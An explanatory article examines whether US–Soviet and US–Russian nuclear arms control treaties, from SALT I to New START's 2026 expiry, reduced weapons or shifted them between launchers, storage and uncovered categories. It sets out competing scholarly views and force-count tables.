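# Did nuclear arms control treaties reduce deployed weapons or only move them?

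## What nuclear treaties count and where the weapons are kept

In nuclear arms control treaties, states agree to limit their nuclear weapons, usually with some way to check that the other side complies. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit long-range weapons in 1972. From then until February 2026, the two countries (with Russia replacing the Soviet Union after 1991) almost always had some limits, either legally in force or observed by mutual promise. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now.

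Specialists still disagree about how much of that fall the treaties caused, and whether the treaties eliminated weapons or only moved them to places the treaties did not cover. Some of the disagreement is about what to count. A government can destroy a missile and keep its warhead, or take the warhead off the missile and keep both. Either step lowers one count and leaves another unchanged.

### Warheads, delivery vehicles and launchers

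A warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes. A delivery vehicle is the missile or bomber that carries it to the target. A launcher is the underground silo, submarine tube, or large truck that a missile is fired from. A bomber needs no launcher, so New START, the most recent treaty, counted each bomber as both a delivery vehicle and a launcher.

The ratio of launchers to delivery vehicles to warheads varies widely. The United States has 400 Minuteman III missiles on land, each in its own silo and carrying one warhead, so there are 400 of each. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the annual count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), list 14 US submarines with room for 280 missiles, or 20 tubes each, and estimate that each missile normally carries four or five warheads. A fully loaded submarine therefore holds 20 launchers, 20 delivery vehicles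 and 80 to 100 warheads.

That difference comes from the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), a set of warheads on one missile that can each be aimed at a separate target. Russia's largest land-based missile, the SS-18, can carry ten warheads. If a treaty counts only silos, a silo holding an SS-18 counts the same as a silo holding a single-warhead Minuteman.

The SALT and START treaties dealt only with strategic weapons, the long-range ones that the two countries can use to hit each other's territory. Non-strategic weapons, also called tactical weapons, have shorter ranges or battlefield roles, such as bombs for fighter aircraft or warheads for anti-ship and air-defence missiles.

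### Why it matters where a weapon sits

Both countries keep strategic weapons in three forces, which Americans call the triad: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on land, submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) at sea, and heavy bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the United States developed three forces largely because each military service wanted part of the arsenal. Officials now justify keeping all three by how well each would survive an attack, how fast it could fire, and how much time it leaves a president to decide.

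Submarines are the most likely to survive a first strike. *U.S. Nuclear Triad*, a U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet, describes them as virtually undetectable under the ocean. Their crews do not need to fire early because an enemy cannot destroy submarines it cannot find.

Silos do not move, and the other side knows where they are. In the early decades the United States valued its land-based missiles anyway, because they could destroy Soviet missiles on the ground, which submarine missiles could not yet do, and because the Pentagon doubted that it could communicate securely with submarines at sea. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (2020), as Soviet missiles improved and the silos grew more vulnerable, the United States put its silo-based missiles on high alert so that crews could launch on warning, before the attacking warheads arrived.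 A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and in that time officials would have to detect the attack, judge whether the warning was real and decide how to respond. The Defense Department defends silos by arguing that they are so numerous and widely scattered that an enemy would need a very large attack to destroy them. Russia keeps some of its land-based missiles on trucks, which are harder to find than silos.

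Bombers are slow, and a president can call them back. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, says crews can also disperse them quickly from their bases, which removes the pressure to "use or lose" them in a crisis. Dispersal works only if there is warning of an attack. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers on the ground. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the fleet had about 67 aircraft before the attacks and about 60 after them. Satellite images from that year show that Russia dispersed many of its bombers to three additional airfields.

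The United States has roughly 1,770 deployed warheads, of which about 970 are on submarines, 400 are in silos, 300 are at bomber bases and about 100 are non-strategic bombs in Europe. Russia has about 1,796 and keeps half of them, some 892, on land-based missiles, with 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. A limit on silos would therefore affect Russia much more than the United States, and Soviet forces were also weighted towards land-based missiles in 1972. Moving a warhead from a silo to a submarine changes the danger without changing any total. Most analysts would call that an improvement, since it removes a reason to strike first.

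### Deployed, stockpile, inventory

A reported "number of nuclear weapons" may be any of several figures, each of which includes the one before it. Under SIPRI's definitions, which are the usual ones, deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes warheads in central storage, which would need some preparation before use, such as fitting components and loading the warhead onto a missile. The total inventory adds retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

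| January 2026 (estimates) | United States | Russia | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 | 4,012 |
| In storage | 1,930 | 2,604 | 5,733 |
| Stockpile (deployed and stored) | 3,700 | 4,400 | 9,745 |
| Retired, not yet dismantled | 1,342 | 1,020 | 2,442 |
| Total inventory | 5,042 | 5,420 | 12,187 |

Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 deployed warheads are on high operational alert, all on ballistic missiles and nearly all American or Russian. These make up a little over half of the deployed warheads and less than a fifth of the inventory.

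The line between deployed and stored weapons is partly a matter of convention. The 500 or so weapons at American and Russian bomber bases count as deployed, although they are normally stored near the aircraft. Russia's non-strategic warheads count as stored, even though some of the depots are close to the bases of the forces that would use them. All the figures are estimates. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600, some 200 above SIPRI's number. Official declarations under New START provided a check on the estimates of strategic weapons until they stopped, although the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead regardless of how many it could carry.

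The mid-1980s peak should be compared with today's total inventory, not with the number of warheads deployed. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, compares a peak of 70,000 warheads with "roughly 12,000 today", which is the total inventory. That is a fall of about 83 per cent. The inventory, which no treaty has ever limited, includes all strategic and tactical warheads, mounted or stored, in every nuclear-armed country.

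The totals can move in opposite directions. Between January 2025 and January 2026 the world inventory fell by 54 warheads, while the stockpile rose by about 130 and the number of deployed warheads by 100. Much of the rise comes from SIPRI's revised view of Russian forces and new judgements about China and India, so it is weak evidence of a build-up that year. The fall in the inventory came entirely from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads that their armed forces had already retired. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) warns that the decline is likely to end, because dismantlement is slowing and deployment of new weapons is speeding up.

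### The treaties

The table below lists seven agreements. Its dates and limits come from the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. Limits apply to each side unless the table gives separate figures.

| Agreement | Signed | In force | What it limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (Interim Agreement) | May 1972 | October 1972 to October 1977 | Launchers: 1,054 silos and 710 submarine tubes for the US; 1,618 and 950 for the USSR |
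| SALT II | June 1979 | Never | Delivery vehicles: 2,250 |
| INF | December 1987 | June 1988 to August 2019 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km: none allowed |
| START I | July 1991 | December 1994 to December 2009 | 1,600 delivery vehicles, and 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules |
| START II | January 1993 | Never | 3,000 to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads; no multiple warheads on land-based missiles |
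| SORT (Moscow Treaty) | May 2002 | June 2003 to February 2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012 |
| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 to February 2026 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers |

SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, INF for Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces and SORT for Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which accompanied SALT I, restricted missile defences and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

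The unit counted changes over time, as the last column shows. In 1972 the negotiators counted silos and launch tubes, which satellites can photograph. By 2010 they were counting the warheads on each missile, which have to be checked in person, so New START provided for inspectors. None of the seven limited stored warheads or required anyone to destroy a warhead. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that START III should cover destroying warheads, but those negotiations were to wait until START II entered into force, and it never did.

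A treaty marked "Never" in the table could still have an effect. President Carter asked the Senate to set SALT II aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments then promised to observe it. President Reagan ended the American promise in May 1986. The longest gap in agreed limits on long-range weapons ran from then until December 1994, when START I, delayed by the Soviet collapse, took effect.

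### How things stand at the end of 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. Inspections had stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep observing the limits informally for a year after the treaty expired. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States never formally answered. A few days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did.

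Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state responsible for arms control, said in Geneva on 6 February that a new agreement should cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the tactical ones that New START left out, and address China's growing arsenal. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, and the country has never been party to an agreement limiting strategic arms. Its ambassador replied the same day that China would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage and that the United States and Russia must cut their arsenals first.

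Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a short declaration. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows that it has one paragraph on nuclear weapons. In that paragraph they reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985, and undertake to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no negotiations on reductions. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, played down the dialogue the next day, saying there were no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, whether with the United States alone or among the three.

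Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes one small sign of movement: Xi's statement for the occasion did not repeat the usual Chinese condition that the others make deep cuts before China will talk. Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to China's build-up. If that account is right, the number shows why the definitions matter. The United States has fewer than 2,000 deployed warheads, but it could reach that number by dismantling its 1,342 retired warheads and 658 of its stored ones, without taking any off missiles.

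### What "moved" can mean

The complaint that treaties only moved weapons covers four different things, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

Weapons can move from one kind of launcher to another, and SALT I explicitly allowed this. It froze the number of silos but let each side add submarine tubes if it dismantled a corresponding number of older launchers, so missiles could move from land to sea. On those terms, the Soviet Union could go from 740 tubes to 950 and the United States from 656 to 710. The total may stay flat during such a shift, so detecting it requires looking at each force separately.

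A country can reduce its deployed warheads by moving them into storage. The United States has about 600 W78 warheads for its Minuteman missiles, with 200 on missiles and 400 in central storage. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* states that the treaty did not track or limit warheads once they had left their launchers. Crews could put stored warheads back on missiles that have room for them, which specialists call uploading. A deployed count that falls faster than the stockpile is a sign that warheads are being moved into storage.

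A weapon can also move to another country. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus held Soviet weapons, and all three sent them to Russia. The United States keeps an estimated 100 to 120 bombs, under American custody, at airbases in European NATO countries. In December 2024 the president of Belarus claimed that his country was hosting "dozens" of Russian nuclear weapons. Satellite images show fences, guarded garages and a rail transfer point being built at a depot near Asipovichy. As of January 2026, however, Kristensen and Korda had found no conclusive public evidence that any warheads had arrived.

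The last meaning is a move to a weapon that no treaty covers, which usually involves shifting a mission or a budget and seldom a physical warhead. SALT I, for example, did not limit bombers, so either side could have spent more on them. This is the hardest kind of displacement to prove. Russia has about 1,794 non-strategic warheads and the United States about 200, a disparity DiNanno called an "intolerable disadvantage", but a large uncovered arsenal may always have been large. To show that a treaty pushed weapons into it, one would want to see the arsenal grow after the limit took effect, and preferably some sign that the limit was the reason. The American government has been inconsistent about recent growth. The Arms Control Association cites a Defense Department estimate of roughly 1,900 Russian non-strategic weapons and rising, whereas the State Department told the Senate in March 2026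 that it saw no indication yet of a large-scale increase in warheads assigned to non-strategic roles. SIPRI's estimate agrees with the State Department.

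## Three views of what the treaties achieved

People who have negotiated, studied or opposed these treaties disagree about what they achieved. One group says the treaties first limited and then cut long-range weapons, and made each side's forces predictable to the other. Another says limits in one place mostly produced weapons in another. A third group, many of them historians, says the treaties recorded force levels that governments had already chosen, or gave each government another way to gain an advantage over its rival. Many people hold parts of more than one of these views.

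### Limits, cuts and predictability

Rose Gottemoeller led the American side in the New START negotiations and still makes the fullest case for the treaties. Gottemoeller (2025), in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, counted from the end of the Cold War, when by her figures the two countries had 12,000 deployed warheads each. START I took each of them down to 6,000, and SORT and New START took them to 1,550. That is a fall of 87 per cent in about thirty years. Her reasoning has three steps:

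1. A government that cannot tell what its rival is building has to assume something near the worst, so it spends more on nuclear weapons than it needs to.
2. Agreed limits, together with exchanges of data, notifications and inspections, shrink the range of things it has to assume.
3. Nuclear planners can then build against a known threat and leave more money for conventional forces.

If that is right, verified limits should give smaller forces and steadier deterrence at the same time.

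In *Strategic competition in an unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty environment*, Gottemoeller (2026) told another Senate committee that deterrence and arms control reinforce each other. Under a treaty, American officials could demand an explanation for anything odd in the Russian forces, and Russia had to reply. She thinks asking has some deterrent value in itself, because it shows Russian officials that they cannot hide much.

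Gottemoeller favoured keeping New START's limits for one more year because Russia has room for more warheads on its missiles and has factories that can make them. She did not want the United States to face a Russian build-up and a Chinese one together. Her first priority is modernising American missiles, submarines and bombers, and she wants the Pentagon to prepare to load extra warheads in case China builds up. Her argument does not depend on trusting Russia or on wanting fewer weapons for their own sake.

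Her best evidence comes from the period after Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending data. Using satellites and other sensors, the United States still found Russian forces at about the treaty's limits. In its report for 2024, which she cites, the State Department found no large-scale activity above the limits but judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

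She also concedes that the two governments destroyed warheads on their own initiative and made some of the cuts in deployed weapons that way too. She argues that diplomacy limited and eventually reduced the weapons "in a predictable manner". This is much weaker than claiming that the treaties caused the whole fall, and it is harder to dispute.

Advocacy groups tend to claim more for the treaties. The Arms Control Association presents them as a progression, and the later limits are tighter. New START allowed 30 per cent fewer deployed warheads than SORT's upper limit, and less than half as many missiles and bombers as START I. In *Thomas Countryman on New START Expiry and the Value of Arms Control* (2026), the chair of the association's board called arms control "the least costly form of national security". In *Christine Wormuth on the Expiration of the New START Treaty*, the president of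 the Nuclear Threat Initiative said that when the treaty ended, the two countries lost its limits, some of the American view into Russian forces, and tools for managing a crisis. She conceded that it was a treaty for the past fifteen years, not the next fifteen.

The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) adds the premise that more American weapons will prompt Russia and China to take countermeasures. Gottemoeller's case does not depend on this premise. If it is true, American restraint should lead to some restraint by Russia and China. Hawkish critics attack it harder than any other premise.

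### Weapons pushed elsewhere

Some people who want far fewer nuclear weapons complain that treaties displace them, and so do some people who think the United States has too few.

Alva Myrdal belonged to the first camp. She headed Sweden's delegation to the Geneva disarmament talks from 1962 to 1973 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982. The talks convinced her that the two superpowers had been working together against everybody else. Time's *Two Disarming Choices* quotes her calling the talks "a kind of occupational therapy".

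Myrdal based her argument on how few weapons deterrence requires. In her Nobel lecture, *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence* (1982), she argued that by about 1960 each superpower could already deal the other a decisive blow. General Maxwell Taylor had advised President Kennedy that 100 to 200 long-range missiles would be enough, and later experts mostly settled on about 400. She thought any more were unnecessary and made the world less stable. By that standard, SALT I allowed each government to keep more than four times what it needed. The Kirkus review of her 1976 book, *The Game of Disarmament*, quotes her description of SALT I as "a mutually agreed continuation of the arms race". In an academic journal, the political scientist Joseph Kruzel summarised the rest of the book's case as being that half-measures gave an illusion of progress that helped keep the competition going.

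A blunter version of the charge is that the powers agreed to limit only what they no longer wanted. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere fits this well. In *Meaningful Arms Control* (1977), Herbert Scoville, a former official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, pointed out that the two countries moved their tests underground and then tested at a higher rate than before. He thought the most one could say for the ban was that it helped the environment.

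Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, came to a similar conclusion while preparing to consider SALT II. In *Reflections: The SALT Process* (1979), an essay for the *New Yorker*, he admitted that he had heard years of progress reports before noticing that SALT I limited missile silos but let the number of warheads grow. The Federation of American Scientists, a leading advocate of arms control, also complained that SALT had "induced" President Carter's rushed decision to build the MX, a large new land-based missile with ten warheads. It expected the Soviet Union to respond by adding more warheads, which would threaten the MX in turn. The *New York Times* had praised SALT II for confining the arms race to specified channels, and Moynihan replied that forcing a flow into a channel speeds it up.

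Domestic politics is part of the mechanism, because presidents often win votes for a treaty by promising weapons that it allows. Scoville thought that Kennedy had to permit extensive underground testing to win wide support for the test ban. When President Nixon sent SALT I to the Senate in 1972, he warned that the country must press on with modernisation, and his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, was urging Congress to fund new submarines and bombers. Carter presented the freedom to build the MX as one of SALT II's advantages. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official who shares almost none of Moynihan's or Scoville's politics, points out that the Senate approved New START after the Obama administration committed to rebuilding the whole triad.

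In *Overselling and Underperforming*, Trachtenberg (2021) wrote that many agreements failed to deliver what their supporters predicted and "at times facilitated" the Soviet and Russian deployments that American negotiators hoped to prevent. He works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think-tank in Virginia that has argued against the treaties for decades. He argues that American governments wanted both countries to stay vulnerable to retaliation so that neither would attack, while Soviet leaders wanted superiority and the ability to destroy American forces, and so signed agreements that left their most important programmes unrestricted. In his account, the United States then cut its forces and put off replacing them, while Moscow built whatever the treaties did not restrict. He concludes that the limits held back the less dangerous side and steered the other towards large, accurate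 missiles with many warheads. He cites an estimate that the Soviet Union had about 2,500 strategic weapons in 1972 and more than 10,000 in the late 1980s.

His colleague Michaela Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, lists the idea that restraint breeds restraint among five fallacies and offers two cases against it. When the United States gave up nationwide missile defence in 1972, American officials expected the Soviet Union to slow its missile programme, but it built faster. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, many people expected Russia to build up, but the two countries signed SORT and cut their nuclear forces. Both cases count against a simple theory of action and reaction, but they do not show that the 1972 agreements caused the Soviet build-up, which might have been as large or larger without them.

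Colin Gray, the British-American strategist whom this camp quotes most, made a broader argument in *House of Cards* (1992). According to the publisher's summary, reproduced in the online catalogue LibraryCat, his "Arms Control Paradox" is that the more motivated nations are to fight, the less interest they take in arms control. Governments can therefore get agreements only when they hardly need them. Trachtenberg (2025) took the title *Why Arms Control Must Fail* from Gray's subtitle and called the opposite belief naive.

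Gray's argument is hard to reconcile with the claim about channelling. If treaties cannot restrain hostile states, it is hard to see how they could have steered Soviet building. Dodge can avoid this conflict because she says that Washington keeps to the letter of its agreements, and even to their "spirit", while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. On that account, a treaty binds only one side. But then the complaint is mostly that the United States disarmed itself, and the treaties did not change where Soviet weapons went.

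### Decisions made for other reasons

Gray liked to ask, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" The joke implies that the politics changes first, governments lose interest in some of their weapons, and diplomats then write the result into a treaty. One can accept this account without sharing Gray's view that arms control is bad for the United States.

The easiest examples for this account come from SALT I. The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers at roughly existing levels, and Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* says the totals matched the force the Pentagon had chosen long before. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009) makes the same point about missile defence, saying the ABM Treaty codified "a fact of life".

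The archives show that neither Moscow nor Washington was giving up a missile defence system it could have had soon. A Soviet scientific committee had decided by October 1967 that a national missile defence was technically impossible, and Moscow cancelled the project. In Washington the obstacle was Congress. Nixon's Pentagon wanted about a dozen defensive sites, but the first phase got through the Senate in August 1969 only because Vice President Agnew broke a 50–50 tie.

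John Maurer, a historian who has studied the American side of those negotiations, thinks more was involved. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), he distinguishes three reasons for wanting an agreement, each based on a theory of why wars start.

| Purpose | What its supporters think causes war | What a good agreement does | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Groups that profit from arms and make war seem normal | Shrinks arsenals and the organisations that live off them | It is one step in a long programme |
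| Stability | Weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Limits those weapons and permits ones that can survive an attack | Permanently |
| Advantage | Aggressive states | Holds the rival back more than oneself | Until it stops being useful |

Maurer treats the pursuit of advantage as a serious way to prevent war, because if some states are more aggressive than others, peace may depend on keeping them weaker. An agreement can do that by slowing a contest until conditions improve, by turning a race in numbers into a race in quality, or by pushing a land power to compete at sea. On this view, displacement is the purpose of the agreement. The side that loses by it may still sign because it misjudges the long-term effects, its leader needs a success at home, or it gains something different from the same text.

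Most agreements serve several purposes. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, wanted a deal that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Supporters of the ABM Treaty also had different aims. The State Department and the arms control agency thought missile defences inherently dangerous and wanted to stop them permanently. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought the United States would eventually build far better defences than the Soviet Union could, and they wanted to hold down Soviet deployment until Congress was ready to fund American defences.

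When Laird and Packard thought Congress might fund four sites, the American delegation began demanding four for every Soviet one. They later wanted thousands of interceptors placed beside missile silos. Nixon settled for two sites for each country, but the treaty preserved what Laird and Packard cared about, including some testing, freedom to do research, and a clause allowing withdrawal. Dodge writes that the treaty prohibited research, but by Maurer's account it did not. In the 1980s disarmament campaigners also came to support the treaty, arguing that countries without defences could safely cut their missiles.

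Maurer's history suggests that the treaty did more than record what Congress would pay for in 1969, because it also blocked deployments that senior officials still wanted in 1971. Critics of the advantage school say that negotiations only ratify the military balance and never shift it. The final numbers give them some support, since the Pentagon asked for four to one and the country got one to one.

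### Why moving weapons to sea could count as success

If the purpose of arms control is stability, a treaty has not necessarily failed when the total number of weapons does not fall. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out this theory in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. Their definition of arms control, quoted in Miller's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), covers any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent if it happens, or less costly to prepare for. Smaller arsenals may help achieve any of these aims, but the definition does not include them as an aim.

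Schelling and Halperin worried that pressure to fire quickly could cause a war that neither side wanted. Whoever fires first might destroy much of the other side's force on the ground, so each side keeps its weapons ready to fire first or, failing that, to be "a close second". In a crisis, each may fire because it expects the other to. Schelling and Halperin's remedy was to favour weapons "relatively better for retaliation than for achieving surprise" (quoted in *Negotiating Primacy*, a 2025 article on the START talks).

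A submarine at sea fits that description much better than a silo. If a country moves 100 warheads from silos to submarines, it can still do as much damage in retaliation, but neither side has as much reason to fire first. Myrdal would see no progress, since the number of warheads has not changed, while Schelling and Halperin would see a good deal. By their test, the clause in SALT I that let each side exchange old launchers for new submarine tubes was one of its better ones.

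The rest of SALT I does poorly on the same test. The agreement capped silos, which were the targets, but did not limit the number of warheads each attacking missile could carry. Schelling himself recognised that this made both sides' land-based forces easier to destroy.

Stability can also conflict with the other aims in Schelling and Halperin's definition. Submarines that nobody can find may make war less likely, but they don't make it less destructive. Kruzel asked Myrdal's readers whether they would prefer a tiny chance of catastrophic destruction or a larger chance of tolerable destruction.

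*Negotiating Primacy* raises the separate problem that the idea of stability was never neutral between the two countries. By an American estimate for 1980, land-based missiles carried 75 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads and 24 per cent of American ones. A rule that cut those missiles first because they were considered destabilising would therefore fall mainly on the Soviet Union.

President Reagan proposed such a rule in May 1982. Each side would cut its missile warheads by at least a third and keep no more than half of the remainder on land. His motives were partly political, since protests against nuclear weapons were growing, and Secretary of State Alexander Haig had told him he needed a dramatic proposal to put him "on the side of the Angels". The Soviet Union protected its own strengths just as carefully in its opening offer, which would have banned long-range cruise missiles, where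 the United States led, and limited each side to between four and six of its newest missile submarines.

Reagan argued that submarines should be spared because their missiles were not accurate enough for a first strike. But the United States was already developing Trident II, a submarine missile accurate enough to threaten silos. His officials called it stabilising because its longer range would let submarines hide in more of the ocean, and said much less about its ability to hit silos. The US Navy could also find and follow Soviet submarines, so Soviet warheads moved to sea were less safe than American ones. *Negotiating Primacy* concludes that START I, which most histories treat as a shared achievement, was a victory for the American idea of stability over the Soviet one. If so, the treaty both made real cuts and helped the United States compete with the Soviet Union, which supports both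 Gottemoeller's view and Maurer's.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and the rival camps often answer different ones.

- What did people count? Gottemoeller starts near the peak and gets a fall of 87 per cent. Trachtenberg starts in 1972 and gets a fourfold Soviet rise by the late 1980s. If one puts his 2,500 Soviet weapons beside New START's limit of 1,550, the fall is 38 per cent in half a century, and even that assumes that the two figures measure the same thing. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that START I would only take the two arsenals back to where they had been in 1982, when the negotiations began.
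- Where did the warheads go? Gottemoeller herself counts on the stored ones: she reassured senators about China by pointing out that the United States had spare warheads to load, while China would have none in reserve even if it deployed 1,500.
- Who did the remaining weapons threaten? Stability theorists distrust missiles that can destroy other missiles, and they are comfortable with forces that can only devastate the enemy's country in reply. A treaty that succeeds by their standard could leave a larger share of the weapons suited to hitting cities.
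- What caused the cuts? Gottemoeller grants that governments made some of them alone, and Gray thought that the easing of hostility came first. To credit the treaties one has to show that the forces would have been larger or less predictable without them. To blame the treaties for the Soviet build-up, as Trachtenberg does, one has to show that it would have been smaller or less dangerous.

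## SALT limited launchers while warheads multiplied

The charge that treaties only redirect an arms race goes back to SALT I, and the agreement's wording partly supports it. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the *Interim Agreement* (1972) in Moscow on 26 May, together with the ABM Treaty. The *Interim Agreement* limits only missile launchers and the submarines that carry them.

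### What the Interim Agreement froze

Article I barred both countries from starting new silos after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those it had begun. Moving a silo means digging a new one, so the article also prevented relocation. Article II barred them from converting silos for light or old missiles into silos for heavy ones. The Americans wanted this ban mainly to stop the spread of the SS-9, then the largest Soviet missile, but the two delegations never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, could only read his government's definition into the record. The delegations did agree that modernising a silo could enlarge it by at most 10 to 15 per cent.

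In the exchange of old launchers for extra submarine tubes, the old launcher could be a land-based one from before 1964 or one on an older submarine. If all the scrapped launchers were on land, the exchange worked like this:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers before any exchange | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes before any exchange | 656 | 740 |
| Land-based launchers after the full exchange | 1,000 | 1,408 |
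| Submarine tubes after the full exchange | 710 | 950 |
| Total in either case | 1,710 | 2,358 |

The United States never used its allowance. It kept its 54 old Titan II missiles into the 1980s and never exceeded 656 submarine tubes. The Soviet Union used the exchange heavily, and the United States monitored it by satellite. Under the agreed procedures, dismantling had to start when a replacement submarine began its sea trials and finish within four months. Crews removed the missile and launch equipment, tore out the silo door and launch tube, and left the hole open for six months before filling it with earth.

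The Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling launchers. According to the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976), it should have finished dismantling 51 by March 1976 but had finished eight. Soviet officials admitted the delay in April and reported on 1 June that all 51 were done. By October, new submarines had raised the requirement to 123 launchers dismantled or being dismantled, and the CIA could see work at sites with 108.

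*US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1989*, by Norris and Cochran, is the best public record of what each side had. This year-by-year count for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, lists 209 Soviet missiles of the two oldest types, the SS-7 and SS-8, at the end of 1975 and none three years later. Over the same period, Soviet submarine missile tubes rose from 771 to 1,002, though the latter figure includes tubes on some old boats outside the limits.

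Each of the 209 old missiles carried one warhead. By the end of 1978, 128 of the tubes were on a new class of submarine, the Delta III, whose missiles carried seven warheads each, or 896 in all, according to Norris and Cochran. Replacing one land-based missile with one on a submarine could therefore increase the number of warheads from one to seven.

The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads per missile. It also left out American aircraft based in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, which Moscow had wanted to include, and missiles on trucks, which Washington had wanted to ban.

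### Why multiple warheads escaped

Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation, argues in *SALT Treaties* that a delay in opening the talks was a major reason warheads multiplied. The two governments had planned to begin in September 1968, but the Soviet Union and its allies occupied Czechoslovakia that August. A new American president then took office and ordered a review, and the delegations first met in November 1969. During the delay, the United States successfully tested deployable MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union.

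After that, neither side had an easy deal to offer. A ban on testing would have kept the Soviet Union from acquiring a weapon the United States already had. American officials were counting on extra warheads to offset the larger number of Soviet launchers.

Verification made limiting warheads even harder, because negotiators wanted an agreement that each country could check without sending anyone into the other's territory. Each could count the other's launchers by satellite, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

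### The arithmetic

The number of warheads a missile force carries is a simple product:

$$\text{warheads} = \text{launchers} \times \text{warheads per launcher}$$

SALT I fixed the number of launchers, but this did not limit the number of warheads, because the number per launcher was already rising in 1972.

The Minuteman III is the cleanest example. In August 1970 the US Air Force began putting it into silos that had held older Minuteman missiles with one warhead each. The new missile carried up to three. By July 1975 it was in 550 silos:

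- before: 550 launchers × 1 warhead = 550 warheads
- after: 550 launchers × 3 warheads = 1,650 warheads

The Air Force had gained 1,100 warheads without digging a single hole. American land-based missiles as a whole went from 1,044 warheads in 1969 to 2,144 in 1975, with 1,054 silos in both years. (Ten of the missiles carried radio transmitters for sending launch orders in a war, which is why there were fewer warheads than silos in 1969.)

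The increase at sea was larger. The US Navy's 656 tubes held 656 separately aimed warheads in 1970. By 1978 the same tubes held 5,120, because most now carried Poseidon missiles with about ten warheads each.

Norris and Cochran's figures for both countries at the end of each year are:

| | 1972 | 1980 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| Missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,646 | 1,668 |
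| Warheads on missiles | 4,028 | 7,040 | 7,870 |
| Bomber weapons | 3,845 | 3,568 | 4,104 |
| All strategic warheads | 7,873 | 10,608 | 11,974 |
| **Soviet Union** | | | |
| Missile launchers | 2,050 | 2,388 | 2,378 |
| Warheads on missiles | 2,005 | 6,912 | 9,292 |
| Bomber weapons | 568 | 568 | 720 |
| All strategic warheads | 2,573 | 7,480 | 10,012 |

Between 1972 and 1985, the number of American missile launchers fell slightly while the warheads on them nearly doubled. The number of Soviet launchers rose by 16 per cent as crews finished silos and submarines already under construction, and the warheads on those launchers more than quadrupled.

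These figures are higher than those the Pentagon published at the time, which were 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972, and 9,000 and 7,000 in January 1981. Norris and Cochran count more bomber weapons. They also assume that each Soviet missile carried as many warheads as it could, or as many as a treaty allowed, because even American intelligence did not know the real loads. Their Soviet totals are therefore probably somewhat high. In both series, however, the Soviet total nearly triples by about 1980.

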